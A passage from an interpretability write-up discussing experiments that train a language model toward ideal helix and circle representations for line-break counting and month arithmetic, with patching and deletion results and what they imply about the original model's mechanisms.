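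They tested widths up to 300 characters and measured how far short of the width the model's first predicted break fell, allowing for the length of the next word. As before, one small addition to the weights learned from the text itself and another only from an ideal helix, both with widths of 20 to 150. The fit is the share of the variation in layer 5 activations that an ideal helix explains for counts from 20 to 150:

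| Training | Average error, in characters | Fit to an ideal helix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| On the text | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| On geometry only | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Output and geometry both improved in each case, but not in proportion. The model trained on the text made smaller errors, although its helix was hardly better than the original.

Copying the three helix coordinates from either trained model into the original again failed to transfer the gain, reducing the error only to 12.9 characters. This time, patching a few other directions was not enough either. With the model trained on geometry as the source, patching the 64 directions that had changed most at layer 5 left the error at 13.6, and it took 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions to recover 68% of the gain. Patching 64 directions in layers 14 to 20 recovered about as much, so the gain seems to be concentrated in fewer directions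 in later layers.

Deleting directions from the original model helps explain why the helix patch had so little effect. When Todd and colleagues deleted the three directions that capture most of the variation between the averages, the error at a width of 150 rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. But they had trained the helix along three other directions, which they found with probes. Deleting those did more harm on longer lines but had little effect at widths up to 150, so in that range the probes could read the count from directions that the model hardly needed.

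### What a successful repair says about the original model

In the line-breaking task, training towards an ideal helix worked less well in the directions the original model depends on than in random ones. Along the three directions whose deletion did so much damage, the helix left the error almost unchanged at 13.2 characters. The same helix in three random directions reduced the error to 10.6, a gain nearly half as large as that from the probe directions. Perhaps forcing an ideal shape onto directions already in use disrupts a format that later layers expect, while a target elsewhere pushes the early layers to count more accurately without that disruption. Because random directions also helped, an improvement after training towards a geometry is weak evidence that the original model used that geometry in those directions.

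The helical shape also contributed little. Training toward the plain character count, read from the activations by a fixed probe, reduced the error to 7.9, close to the 7.3 for the helix.

Todd and colleagues describe their results as a functional validation of the earlier accounts. The evidence for this is stronger for the months task. Random planes and wrongly assigned numbers made the model worse on that task, and training worked best with targets around layers 18 to 20, where Feucht and colleagues had located the addition. Feucht and colleagues' account correctly predicted which variables, periods and layers would be useful. Training on correct answers also sharpened the decimal circles for the total much more than circles with other periods, although that training did not target circles. This makes it more likely that the circles are part of the computation, but it does not show how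 much of the original model's answer depends on them.

The training results also leave it unclear where the original model goes wrong. When Todd and colleagues trained single layers on correct answers, changes up to about layer 14 corrected nearly all the mistakes on totals from 25 to 36, and later changes hardly helped. Retraining all the weights in layers 16 to 31 raised overall accuracy only to 49.8%, compared with 62.7% for layers 0 to 15. But Feucht and colleagues found that when the model named the wrong month, it had often computed the right total and failed to convert it. Because the later layers do the conversion, we might expect training to help most there.

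Both findings could be true. An unchanged conversion step might work better when it receives a cleaner total from the early layers, even if that step caused many of the original mistakes. Hase and colleagues found that the best place to edit a fact isn't necessarily where tracing locates it. Similarly, a calculation may be best repaired somewhere other than where it fails.
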